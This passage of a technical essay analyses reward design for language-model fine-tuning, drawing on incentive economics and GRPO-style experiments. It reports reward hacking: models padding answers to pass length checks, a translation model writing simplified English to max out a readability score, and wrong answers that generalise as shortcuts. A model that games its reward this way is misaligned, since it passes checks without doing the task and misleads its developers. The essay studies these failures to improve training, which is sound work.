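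Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who divides one pool of attention between tasks and doesn't mind which task gets it. Any difference in pay then sends all the effort to the better-paid task. They prove that a fixed wage is best for a home contractor if the owner can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without those unmeasured qualities. The proof assumes that the contractor will do some work without any incentive.

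Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes two ways to encourage a task that is hard to measure. The employer can pay for it based on whatever poor measure exists, or pay less for the tasks that compete with it. The employer can also divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one employee with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. NVIDIA and DeepSeek divide work in a similar way when they train specialist models. But each company then combines its specialists into one model, which has to make the solar-panel answer both long enough and friendly.

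Competition between tasks calls for a weaker reward only when the measure of one task is missing, biased or too risky for the worker. Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, assumes that each measure is unbiased, meaning right on average however noisy, and that the worker cares only about average pay. For a family of cost functions that includes the one above, Zuo proves that the best pay rates are then proportional to the values of the tasks, regardless of *k*. An LLM judge can measure friendliness, but developers cannot assume that its scores are unbiased, since judges tend to favor longer answers.

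### When the measure rewards the wrong activity

Sometimes a single measure rises with both useful and useless work. Holmström gives the example of a measure *x* = *e*₁ + *e*₂, where *e*₁ is the work the employer values and *e*₂ is manipulation. If the two kinds of effort cost ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²), a worker paid *a* per unit of *x* chooses *a* units of each, and the net benefit is *a* − *a*². The net benefit is 0.25 at a rate of 0.5 but falls to zero at a rate of 1, where the effort costs as much as it is worth.

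Holmström illustrates this with the bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

Empty compliance works the same way, with padding as the manipulation. Padding may also be much easier for the language model to learn than explaining, and if so, the reward will mostly produce padding.

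### Incomplete contracts and incomplete rewards

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this economics to AI. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is costly, and courts could not verify some things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI rewards have gaps for similar reasons, and that a wrongly specified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Developers should therefore look for the best incomplete reward.

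They apply the multitask model to a self-driving car. A developer can easily reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but making room for other drivers is hard to reward. A strong reward for speed may make the car less cooperative. The developer may therefore need to set the speed reward lower than would be best if only speed mattered, and in some cases should not reward an easily measured outcome at all. For the solar-panel prompt, this would mean giving the word count less weight than its reliability seems to justify. The argument is theoretical and depends on speed and cooperation being in competition.

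Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain why incomplete contracts often work well between people. Someone paid only to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, because law, custom and the risk of a bad reputation supply the missing terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Today's language models fall between these cases, because they have learned a great deal about custom from text. A model may well write a friendly answer without being rewarded for it, but a reward for length alone won't preserve that habit if training starts to weaken it.

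### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim a more general result. In their model, the quality of an answer has several dimensions, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The AI divides a fixed amount of effort among all the dimensions. Each dimension has a true value *w*, and the evaluated ones also have a reward *r*. The AI behaves as if an evaluated dimension were worth λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* and an unevaluated one only (1 − λ)*w*, where λ is how much the evaluation influences the AI relative to the true goal. Wang and Huang prove that the AI never puts more effort into an unevaluated dimension than the ideal allocation would, and usually puts in less.

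For example, suppose two dimensions each have a true value of 1, but only one has a reward, also of 1. If λ is 0.5, the AI treats the rewarded dimension as worth 1 and the other as worth 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the AI then puts 80% of its effort into the rewarded dimension and 20% into the other, when the ideal split would be even.

The paper adds a "distortion index" to the 1991 model. The index is the AI's effective value for a dimension divided by the dimension's true value. A developer who can inspect a reward model could calculate it before deployment and see which qualities are at risk. But the index is less informative than Wang and Huang suggest. They state that a dimension gets too much effort if its reward is above its true value. As a counterexample, suppose three dimensions each have a true value of 1, their rewards are 2, 10 and 0, and λ is again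 0.5. The first has an index of 1.5, yet it gets about 7% of the effort when the ideal is a third, because nearly all the effort goes to the second.

The main proof also assumes that effort on one dimension never improves another and that total effort is fixed, so more effort on one always means less for the rest. But a phrase like "drinks sunshine" adds to the word count while making the answer friendlier and more imaginative. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such overlaps weaken the distortion, but argue that some of it remains unless the overlap is perfect.

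Even where the proof holds, it compares the trained model with what an ideal allocation of effort would have produced, not with the model before training. Suppose training raises the share of friendly answers from 60% to 65%, when the ideal allocation would have raised it to 75%. Friendliness has then fallen short as predicted, even though it has improved. The proof is therefore consistent with measured and unmeasured behavior both improving by unequal amounts, as well as with one improving at the other's expense.

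Wang and Huang's theorem also does not apply directly to a mixed reward, in which a judge scores the fuzzy constraints. They count a single overall score as covering only one dimension, but the evaluation in their own formula is a weighted sum, which can reward several qualities at once. The theorem applies to the dimensions that neither code nor the judge scores, such as the truth of the explanation if nobody asked the judge about it.

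### Evidence from medicine, schools and software projects

In 2004 the UK began linking up to 25% of family doctors' income to targets such as recording patients' blood pressure. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), examined the records of 653,500 patients at 148 practices in England. For 23 activities that the scheme rewarded and 19 that it did not, they projected each activity's trend from the three years to 2003 and compared it with what the doctors did afterwards.

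In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities beat their projections, while the unrewarded ones showed no overall change. By the third year, unrewarded measurements, such as certain blood tests, were 5.6 percentage points below projection. Unrewarded prescribing was also below projection overall, though results varied widely between activities. Care in both unrewarded groups had still improved since the first year of the scheme, so the apparent harm was that it improved more slowly than the earlier trend implied.

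This conclusion depends heavily on the projections, because the scheme began everywhere at once and left no practices for comparison. A later review gives reason to doubt them. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, combined results from 11 studies and found that the median rewarded activity was 6.1 points above projection after one year but only 0.7 after three. If improvement was slowing for all kinds of care, the projections were too high, and the shortfall in unrewarded care may not reflect neglect. The review also put unrewarded care 1.9 points below projection after three years, but that figure comes from a single paper whose 19 activities divide into the same two groups as those of Doran and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their result.

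In Kenya, researchers randomly divided 100 rural schools into 50 whose teachers could earn rewards for test scores and 50 whose teachers could not (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, 2008). *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010), a fuller analysis, found that students in the reward schools scored higher on the exams linked to the rewards but not on unrelated exams. Their teachers held more test preparation sessions but did not attend more often or assign more homework. The extra effort seems to have made students better at particular exams, with little wider learning.

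A larger trial in India had a different result. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) studied 300 government-run primary schools in Andhra Pradesh. Teachers could earn individual bonuses in 100 schools, group bonuses in another 100, and no bonuses in the rest. The bonuses depended on mathematics and language scores and averaged about 3% of a year's salary. After two years, students in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They also did significantly better in science and social studies, for which there was no bonus.

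Muralidharan and Sundararaman had identified two conditions that make such a result more likely. The first is that teachers are already doing little, so a bonus can increase their total effort. In an earlier national study, a quarter of Indian teachers were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were teaching. The second is that preparing students for the test is close to good teaching. They attributed the gains to teachers teaching more, and more effectively, when they were present. For a language model, the corresponding questions are whether it still has easy improvements to make and whether satisfying a constraint tends to make the answer better.

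Researchers can detect harm only to what they measure, so the unrewarded outcomes in these studies were all blood tests, prescriptions and exam scores. The studies have no data on a doctor's patience with an anxious person, which is closer to a fuzzy constraint.

Software projects provide weaker evidence about qualities that are harder to measure. Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice*, surveyed 103 practitioners. About 12% said their projects did not document quality requirements. One respondent wrote that testers can derive test cases from functional requirements quite easily but have no method for quality requirements. Another described quality requirements as "not explicitly tested" and treated as background common sense. These answers suggest that some projects check quality requirements less than functional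 ones. They do not show that checking functional requirements made the software worse in other ways, since the survey measured neither the products nor the effect of any incentive. Projects might also neglect quality requirements because testing them is expensive or because they have no agreed numerical targets.

### What competes inside a language model?

The analogy with workers fails because a language model has no distaste for effort. A teacher has limited energy and would often rather be doing something else, which is why *k* can be positive, but a language model uses the same computation to produce a friendly word as an unfriendly one. It also doesn't fear an uncertain income, as workers do in Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, where that fear makes noisy measurement costly. And a teacher on a fixed wage can still teach well out of conviction, whereas a language model that gets the same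 reward for every response learns nothing from it. If checkable and fuzzy constraints compete in training, it must be for some other reason.

One possible source of harm is a constraint that rules out good answers. For instance, the readability limit of grade 1 excludes the sentence about the roof's dark hat, however heavily the reward weights imagination. This conflict is part of the task, so a human writer would face it too. A minimum of 160 words excludes very few good explanations for a child, so it gives much less reason to expect harm.

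Limited length is another reason. If the prompt allowed at most 40 words and required five keywords, fitting in the keywords would leave fewer words for the comparison with a hat. Similarly, a reasoning model with a cap on its total output may use some of that output to count words. A minimum length has the opposite effect because it gives the model more room to be imaginative.

Competition can also come from limits on how far training may move the model. Many recipes subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's responses become less like those of the starting model. In the equations above, this penalty can replace the cost of effort, with *t*₁ and *t*₂ as the changes in checkable and fuzzy performance. Then *k* is negative if the same adjustment, such as closer attention to every part of the prompt, improves both, and positive if they require conflicting changes, such as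 terse lists for one and warm storytelling for the other.

Unlike a penalty, a fixed limit on the total change makes even unrelated skills compete. Suppose *k* is zero and training must stop when *t*₁² + *t*₂² reaches 1. With equal rewards, each skill improves by 0.71. Doubling the reward for the checkable skill raises its gain to 0.89 and lowers the other's to 0.45. This kind of competition makes the gains unequal, but both skills still end up better than before training.

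Under a penalty, fuzzy performance falls below its starting level only if *t*₂ is negative, which happens only if *a*₂ is less than *k*·*a*₁. The two skills must conflict, and the fuzzy reward must be too weak to compensate. With *k* at 0.5, friendliness declines only if its reward is less than half as strong as the reward for length.

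## How does the training algorithm weigh a code check against a fuzzy score?

The relative strength of the two rewards therefore matters a lot, and it depends on more than the weights a developer chooses. GRPO compares each response only with the others in its group, so a score can influence training only where it differs between them. If length and friendliness each have a weight of 1, the one whose scores differ more within the group has more influence.

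GRPO adds up the scores for each response and then standardizes the total. If *R* is a response's total reward, its advantage is

*A* = (*R* − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*)

The algorithm computes both the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from the group's totals. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative, and an advantage further from zero produces a larger change. As Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, every token in the response shares the same advantage, even though a verifier usually checks only a few positions.

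Suppose the model writes four answers to the solar-panel prompt. Code gives each answer 1 or 0 for length, and a judge scores its friendliness from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Length check | Friendliness | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.65 | 1.65 | +0.88 |
| B | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | +1.10 |
| C | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1.10 |
| D | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.88 |

Training makes A's phrasing more likely and D's less likely, even though D is the friendliest answer and A the least friendly. Length and friendliness have equal weight, but the length scores differ by a whole point and the friendliness scores by at most 0.2.

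### The score that varies more has more influence

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how much each reward contributes. For a very large group, they prove that the correlation between one reward *R*ᵢ and the advantage is

Corr(*R*ᵢ, *A*) = (*σ*ᵢ² + *X*ᵢ) / (*σ*ᵢ·*σ*)

Here *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward, *σ* is the standard deviation of the total, and *X*ᵢ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. A correlation of 1 means the advantage rises linearly with the reward, and 0 means knowing the reward doesn't help predict the advantage.

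If the rewards are uncorrelated, *X*ᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to *σ*ᵢ/*σ*. A pass/fail check has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the pass rate, so it is 0.5 when half the answers pass. Suppose the judge's scores cluster around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total then has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.01), or about 0.51. The length check's correlation with the advantage is 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98, and the judge's is 0.1/0.51, or about 0.20. These correlations change as more answers pass.

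| Pass rate | Standard deviation of the check | Check's correlation with the advantage | Judge's correlation with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 98% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0 | None | 1 |

Equal weights favor the check early in training and give the judge's score more influence later. Changing the weights has a limited effect. At a 50% pass rate, halving the length check's weight still leaves it with a correlation of 0.93 with the combined reward, compared with 0.37 for the judge's score. The developer would have to cut the check's weight to a fifth to make the two equal, and the weight needed would change with the pass rate.

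The covariance term can raise or lower the judge's correlation with the advantage. At a 50% pass rate, that correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.46 if longer answers tend to be friendlier, with a correlation of 0.3 between the two scores. It falls to −0.10 if longer answers tend to be less friendly, with a correlation of −0.3. Friendlier answers then have slightly lower advantages on average, even though friendliness adds to the reward. This happens whenever the negative correlation is stronger than the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is 0.2 here. The model of two competing tasks has a similar condition, in which the weaker reward has to compensate for the conflict, but here a reward's strength depends on its spread as well as its weight.

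A code check dominates because its pass/fail scores use the whole range from 0 to 1, while a judge's scores often don't. The formula doesn't distinguish between code checks and judges, so the judge would dominate if its scores varied more than the check's.

### What happens as more answers pass?

If all the total rewards in a group are equal, their standard deviation is zero, and the usual solution is to set every advantage to zero (*SCOPE-RL*, 2026). This applies to judged rewards too, so a group with identical rubric scores produces no update "no matter how high that score is" (*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, 2026).

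When every answer in a group passes the length check, a mixed reward still differs between answers because of friendliness, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences. Scoring 0.1 higher on friendliness adds about 0.2 to an answer's advantage when half the answers pass, and 1 when they all do.

The figures in the table assume a very large group. In a group of 16 with a 98% pass rate, every answer passes 72% of the time, and then only the judge's score affects the advantage. If exactly one answer fails, the check's correlation with the advantage is about 0.92, and a failing answer that is otherwise average gets an advantage of about −3.6. The model is therefore trained mostly on friendliness, with an occasional heavy penalty for a short answer.

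A code check has the most influence when its pass rate is near 50%. Very hard checks lose influence just as very easy ones do, because the standard deviation is the same whether 2% or 98% of answers pass. A developer who keeps replacing mastered constraints with harder ones may therefore keep the pass rate in the range where the check dominates the fuzzy score, so the check's influence may never decline.

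*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sequence in mathematics. They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered, but under plain GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. Both rewards were automatic checks, so the run shows a model learning an easy reward faster than a hard one, but it doesn't test a fuzzy score.

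The more mechanical reward does not always saturate first. *SAW* (2026) reports a training run in which correctness quickly approached its maximum while the format score kept varying. Format then had more relative variation for most of training, although it was presumably the less important goal.

### Spread and noise in judge scores

The standard deviation of 0.1 is an assumption, and real judges may spread their scores more widely. Rubric scores can bunch together partly because each one is an average of category scores. If one answer is friendlier and another is more accurate, their averages can be close even though their category scores are far apart. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging reduces variance as long as the categories have similar variances and are not perfectly correlated.

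In a test on medical questions, a model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a judge scored them against criteria written by experts. The overall score had an average variance of 0.10 (a standard deviation of about 0.32), while scores for single categories such as accuracy or communication had variances of 0.16 to 0.20. If the overall score were combined with a check that half the answers pass, its correlation with the advantage would be 0.53, compared with 0.85 for the check. The check would still dominate, but by much less than in the example.

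A wide spread is useful only if it reflects real differences between answers. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that unreliable judging affects the direction of GRPO's updates. Suppose real differences in friendliness have a standard deviation of 0.06, and random error in the judge's scores has one of 0.08. Variances add, which gives the judge's scores their standard deviation of 0.1. At a 50% pass rate, the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the judge's score but only 0.12 with real friendliness.

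If the random error grows to 0.3, the judge's score varies much more, so its correlation with the advantage rises to 0.52. The correlation between real friendliness and the advantage falls to 0.10. A developer who looked only at the judge's share of the reward would conclude that friendliness had become much more important, when training had become slightly worse at rewarding it. Developers can reduce this noise. *Judging the Judges* (2026), for example, proposes neutralizing the reward of any response on which two judges strongly disagree.

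Random error also slows learning without favoring any particular behavior. A systematic error, such as a judge's preference for long answers, gives the model a pattern to learn. In the solar-panel example, it would also make the judge's score covary positively with the length check, so longer answers would seem friendlier.

### A readability formula against a translation score

Ichihara and colleagues tested their theory on English-to-Japanese translation. They trained three models, each with about three billion parameters, using two equally weighted rewards: BLEURT, a learned score for how well a translation matches a reference translation, and jReadability, a formula for how easy a Japanese text is to read. They show training curves for only one model, Sarashina, and its readability reward had the larger standard deviation throughout training.

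For Llama, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while translation accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, chose the trained model's translation over the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. The trained model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one case of empty compliance, its "translation" was a simplified English version of the English original, which scored 0.99 for readability even though a Japanese reader may not understand it.

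The pattern was milder in the other two models. Sarashina's readability rose from 0.70 to 0.86, while its accuracy, measured by BLEURT, fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Qwen's readability rose from 0.66 to 0.74, and its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.65. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, still preferred the trained model's translations 66% of the time for Sarashina and 53% of the time for Qwen.

The difference in spread was only part of the cause. The readability score was also seriously flawed, since it rated English text as excellent Japanese, and correcting such a flaw can remove most of the damage. The researchers tested this by training Llama to translate into Chinese with a different readability score. After ordinary GRPO, 68.7% of the outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training. Adding a large penalty for any output that a language detector did not identify as Chinese reduced the figure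 to 1.2%. The judge's preference for the trained model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, and translation accuracy ended at 0.70 instead of 0.62. With a sound check, the model improved on both rewards even though GRPO still gave more influence to the one that varied more.

In a third experiment, the learned score improved while the mechanical one fell. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to answer general requests, using a reward model to score quality and a formula that gave up to 1 point for matching the length of a reference answer. The reward model's scores had no such limit and averaged above 5. Under GRPO, Llama's quality score rose from 5.26 to 5.56, while its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.37. Qwen's scores changed in the same way. This matches the theory's prediction that training gives less weight to the reward with the smaller spread, which here was the length score.

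### Normalizing each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues therefore changed the order of the calculation. Their method, MO-GRPO, standardizes each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

*A* = Σᵢ (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*ᵢ)) / std(*R*ᵢ)

With *K* uncorrelated rewards, each now has a correlation of 1/√*K* with the advantage, whatever its spread. For length and friendliness, the correlation is about 0.71 each, instead of 0.98 and 0.20. The advantages of the four solar-panel answers are −0.41 for A, +1.00 for B, −1.00 for C and +0.41 for D. Because D's advantage is positive, training makes its friendly phrasing more likely even though D is too short.

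In the Japanese experiment, this change kept Llama's accuracy at 0.66 while readability rose slightly to 0.69, and the judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's in 68.8% of comparisons. The other two models also got their highest preference rates this way. In a further test, the researchers used a simpler method, estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation before training and keeping them fixed, and it worked about as well. They conclude that giving each reward a sensible scale matters more than recalculating that scale for every group. With the reward model and the length formula, however, MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, so the training achieved very little, although the researchers regard this as the right outcome for conflicting goals.

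GDPO, which Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, uses the same separate normalization and then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. They were addressing a different problem. In a group of two answers, plain GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether one answer passes just one more check than the other or passes both checks while the other passes neither. GDPO makes the advantages twice as large in the second case as in the first.

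GDPO's benefits in the experiments were mostly moderate. In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to call software tools, with one reward for choosing the correct call and another for the format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with plain GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO with the length limit, and 29.4% after GDPO. GDPO therefore prevented nearly all of the loss in accuracy while cutting the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

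Liu and colleagues also tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as some newer versions of GRPO do. The tool-calling model then never learned the format. Ichihara and colleagues had proved that this variant gives each reward the same correlation with the advantage as plain GRPO, so one reward dominating the other within a group can't explain the difference. The size of the updates probably does. The correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and the format score from 0 to 1. In a group where only format varied, the division would have magnified the differences in score. Without it, the updates from that group stayed small compared with those from other groups.

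Results elsewhere conflict. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and for keeping within a length limit. The smaller model's average accuracy rose from 25.8% to 39.0% after training on the plain sum of the two rewards, but fell to 13.4% after GDPO. The larger model's rose from 33.3% to 46.3% with the sum and fell to 14.7% with GDPO. The GDPO models kept within the length limit, the easier task, about 98% and 100% of the time, but were less accurate than before training.

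Separate normalization alone cannot have caused this collapse. When Jiang and colleagues tested it without GDPO's rescaling across the batch, accuracy was 38.8% and 45.4%, nearly the same as for the plain sum. The rescaling step, or some detail of how they applied it, must account for most of the difference. In their tool-use tests, GDPO was slightly more accurate than the plain sum at both model sizes.

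Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, found that GDPO worked clearly better than GRPO in a similar mathematics task. They trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model to give correct and short answers. Average accuracy was 47.8% before training, 33.2% after GRPO and 42.6% after GDPO. Both methods therefore produced a trade-off between accuracy and brevity, but GDPO's separate normalization made it smaller.

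The choice between GDPO and GRPO seems to matter very little for prompts with many checkable constraints. Zhai and colleagues trained two models on prompts with 5 to 13 constraints each, treating every constraint as its own pass/fail reward. On instruction-following benchmarks, one model averaged 61.4% with GDPO and 61.1% with GRPO, and the other averaged 56.7% and 56.5%. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Pass/fail checks have fairly similar spreads unless their pass rates are extreme, so normalization has less imbalance to correct.

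None of these experiments combined a code check with a judge's score for a quality like friendliness. The closest is *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to write image captions. Language models scored each caption's accuracy, completeness and style, and normalizing these three scores separately worked better than adding them before normalizing. This suggests that separate normalization can work with judged scores, but it doesn't show what happens when one of the rewards is an exact check that takes little compute.

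### When equal influence is a mistake

Separate normalization gives small differences in a score as much weight as large ones. Suppose 16 answers are equally friendly and the judge's scores vary between 0.74 and 0.76 by chance. Standardizing gives these chance differences as much influence as passing or failing the length check. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO in general. When the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the minimum error in its updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward if nothing else changes.

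The same problem affects plain GRPO once every answer passes the check, because normalization then magnifies only the judge's score. Normalizing each reward separately causes the problem from the start of training. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that giving rewards equal influence can be a mistake when one is less reliable, and suggest weighting them by reliability.

Jiang and colleagues instead weight each standardized reward by its standard deviation to suppress rewards with low variance, which they regard as noisy. But multiplying a standardized score by its standard deviation undoes the standardization, so within each group their method ranks the answers exactly as the plain sum does and changes only the size of the update. It had the highest accuracy of all their methods for combining rewards, so controlling the size of updates may be valuable in itself. For a developer worried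 about friendliness, however, it leaves the original imbalance in place. Low variance may mean that the judge is guessing or that it is reliably detecting small differences, and the developer cannot tell which from the variance alone.

Wang and colleagues also object that separate normalization keeps the judge's score from gaining influence later in training. If format scores range from 97 to 99 out of 100, standardizing makes that gap count as much as one from 10 to 90, so training keeps improving the model's format when it has much more to gain elsewhere. They therefore reduce a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum.

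This objection is strongest for checks with partial credit. With a pass/fail length check, a group in which every answer passes provides no signal about length under either method, so at a 98% pass rate and a group size of 16, the check affects only about 28% of groups. The rare failures still have a large effect, because separate normalization gives a lone failing answer a check score of about −3.9 before adding the judge's part.

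### Adding, requiring and gating

Adding the scores is one way to combine them. A developer can also give an answer a point only if it passes the check and the judge's score reaches some threshold, or use one score as a gate, so that the other counts only if the first is good enough. The table shows the advantages of the same four answers under each rule, with a friendliness threshold of 0.7 where the rule needs one.

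| Rule | A (passes, 0.65) | B (passes, 0.75) | C (fails, 0.75) | D (fails, 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | +0.88 | +1.10 | −1.10 | −0.88 |
| Normalize each score, then add | −0.41 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.41 |
| Require both | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Friendliness counts only if the length check passes | +0.94 | +1.06 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| The length point counts only if friendliness is at least 0.7 | −0.80 | +1.71 | −0.57 | −0.34 |

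Every rule favors B, which does reasonably well on both measures, but the rules score A and D differently. Requiring an answer to pass both tests gives a delightful answer of 158 words the same score as a dull one of 80 words. It can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. If only 5% of answers reach the friendliness threshold and half of those pass the length check, a group of 16 has no successful answer about two-thirds of the time.

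A gate's effect depends on which score is conditional on the other. If friendliness counts only when the length check passes, the check matters even more, because failing it also forfeits the friendliness score. A dull answer of the right length then scores far higher than a friendly one that is slightly short. Ye and colleagues use this kind of gate, counting a caption's style score only if its length is within set limits of a reference caption's. If the gate is reversed, the length point counts only for answers that are already friendly, and A becomes the worst answer of the four.

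Liu and colleagues tested the reverse kind of gate on mathematics, giving the length point only to correct answers. Before adding the gate, they tried lowering the weight of the length reward for a seven-billion-parameter model. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by just over one percentage point at most, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The gate had a larger effect. With GDPO, it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With plain GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%.

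A gate of this kind is only as reliable as the score that controls it. Code could check a gate based on whether a mathematics answer is correct, but a friendliness score depends on a judge's assessment. If that score controls the length point, a small error near the threshold can add or remove the whole point, which is as large an effect as failing the length check.

### Shortcuts that work on many prompts

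These calculations cover a single prompt, but a model uses the same weights for every prompt. If repeating a sentence earns the length point on the solar-panel prompt, the update also makes repetition more likely on other prompts. Whether repetition spreads depends on the rewards it receives there.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a very small model that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64. This kept the verifier's error rate constant and changed only how many problems a given wrong answer would pass.

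Before training, about 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one of the 64 problems, but it rose to 16.0% when the same wrong answer worked on all of them. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on every problem. If it fails on the other 63, it scores below its group's average there, so training on those problems makes it less likely. An answer that works on all 64 has no such problems to counteract the reward.

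The increase from 12.8% to 16.0% is weak evidence that training amplifies a universal shortcut, because the ten runs ended between 2% and 56% and half ended below 12.8%. The effect was much stronger when the researchers used GRPO with groups of eight sampled answers. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose by 66 percentage points for the universal shortcut and fell by 10 for the shortcut that worked on a single problem. Larger training steps also made the universal shortcut more harmful. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that updates from one problem could not affect another, it no longer mattered how many problems shared a wrong answer.

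This is a reason to worry about checks such as minimum length. Padding satisfies a 160-word minimum on almost any prompt, so few prompts discourage it unless another part of the reward does. Including many maximum lengths in the training set would also discourage padding, because it fails those checks. A judge can have similarly general weaknesses. If it always accepts a cheerful opening as evidence of friendliness, that opening is as general a shortcut as padding.

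Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to the verifier. Both removed the same number of wrong answers, but the first removed a shortcut that worked on every problem, and the second removed scattered errors that each worked on only one. After training, the model was correct 98.7% of the time with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. With larger training steps the gap grew to 38 percentage points, although about 6 of those points appeared even without shared weights. The verifier's own reward was at least 97% of the maximum in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would not have seen the difference.

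The experiment was very different from training a real language model. The answers had two digits, the model had about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers had deliberately taught it the wrong answers beforehand. A language model would have to discover padding by itself, and padding can be many different texts instead of one fixed string. The result is a reason to look for shortcuts that succeed across many prompts, but it doesn't show how often a model trained on length checks will find them.

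## Does answer quality fall when code checks are rewarded?

Two teams have trained real language models on code-checked constraints and compared answer quality before and after. In both studies code supplied the whole reward, so they test the extreme case in which fuzzy qualities have zero weight, rather than a mixed reward. For that case, the model of two competing tasks predicts that quality will fall below its starting level if the two tasks conflict even slightly.

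### One model before and after

Pyatkin and colleagues started from the open eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after it had finished direct preference optimization (DPO), a training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. They took requests from the data used to teach Tülu 3 to follow instructions and added several constraints to each, using IFEval's 25 templates and 29 of their own. They used a list of conflicts to avoid combining contradictory constraints. They then trained the model with GRPO for about 2,000 steps with 16 responses per prompt, which took about a day on eight GPUs. The reward was a weighted sum of the checks a response passed and did not depend on whether the response answered the request.

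| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, word-level constraints only | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

Pyatkin and colleagues call the harm to other benchmarks slight. That is fair for mathematics and knowledge, but the model lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval score. It apparently retained its knowledge but became worse at writing answers that a judge prefers. This trade-off is unusually clear because AlpacaEval's requests have no added constraints that could have made the answers worse.

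Verifiable rewards don't always cause this decline. The released version of Tülu 3 also went through RLVR after the same DPO stage, and its scores of 28.9 on IFBench and 34.5 on AlpacaEval are both slightly higher than before RLVR. It gained much less on constraints, so the decline may depend on how heavily the training emphasizes them or on what else is in the training set.

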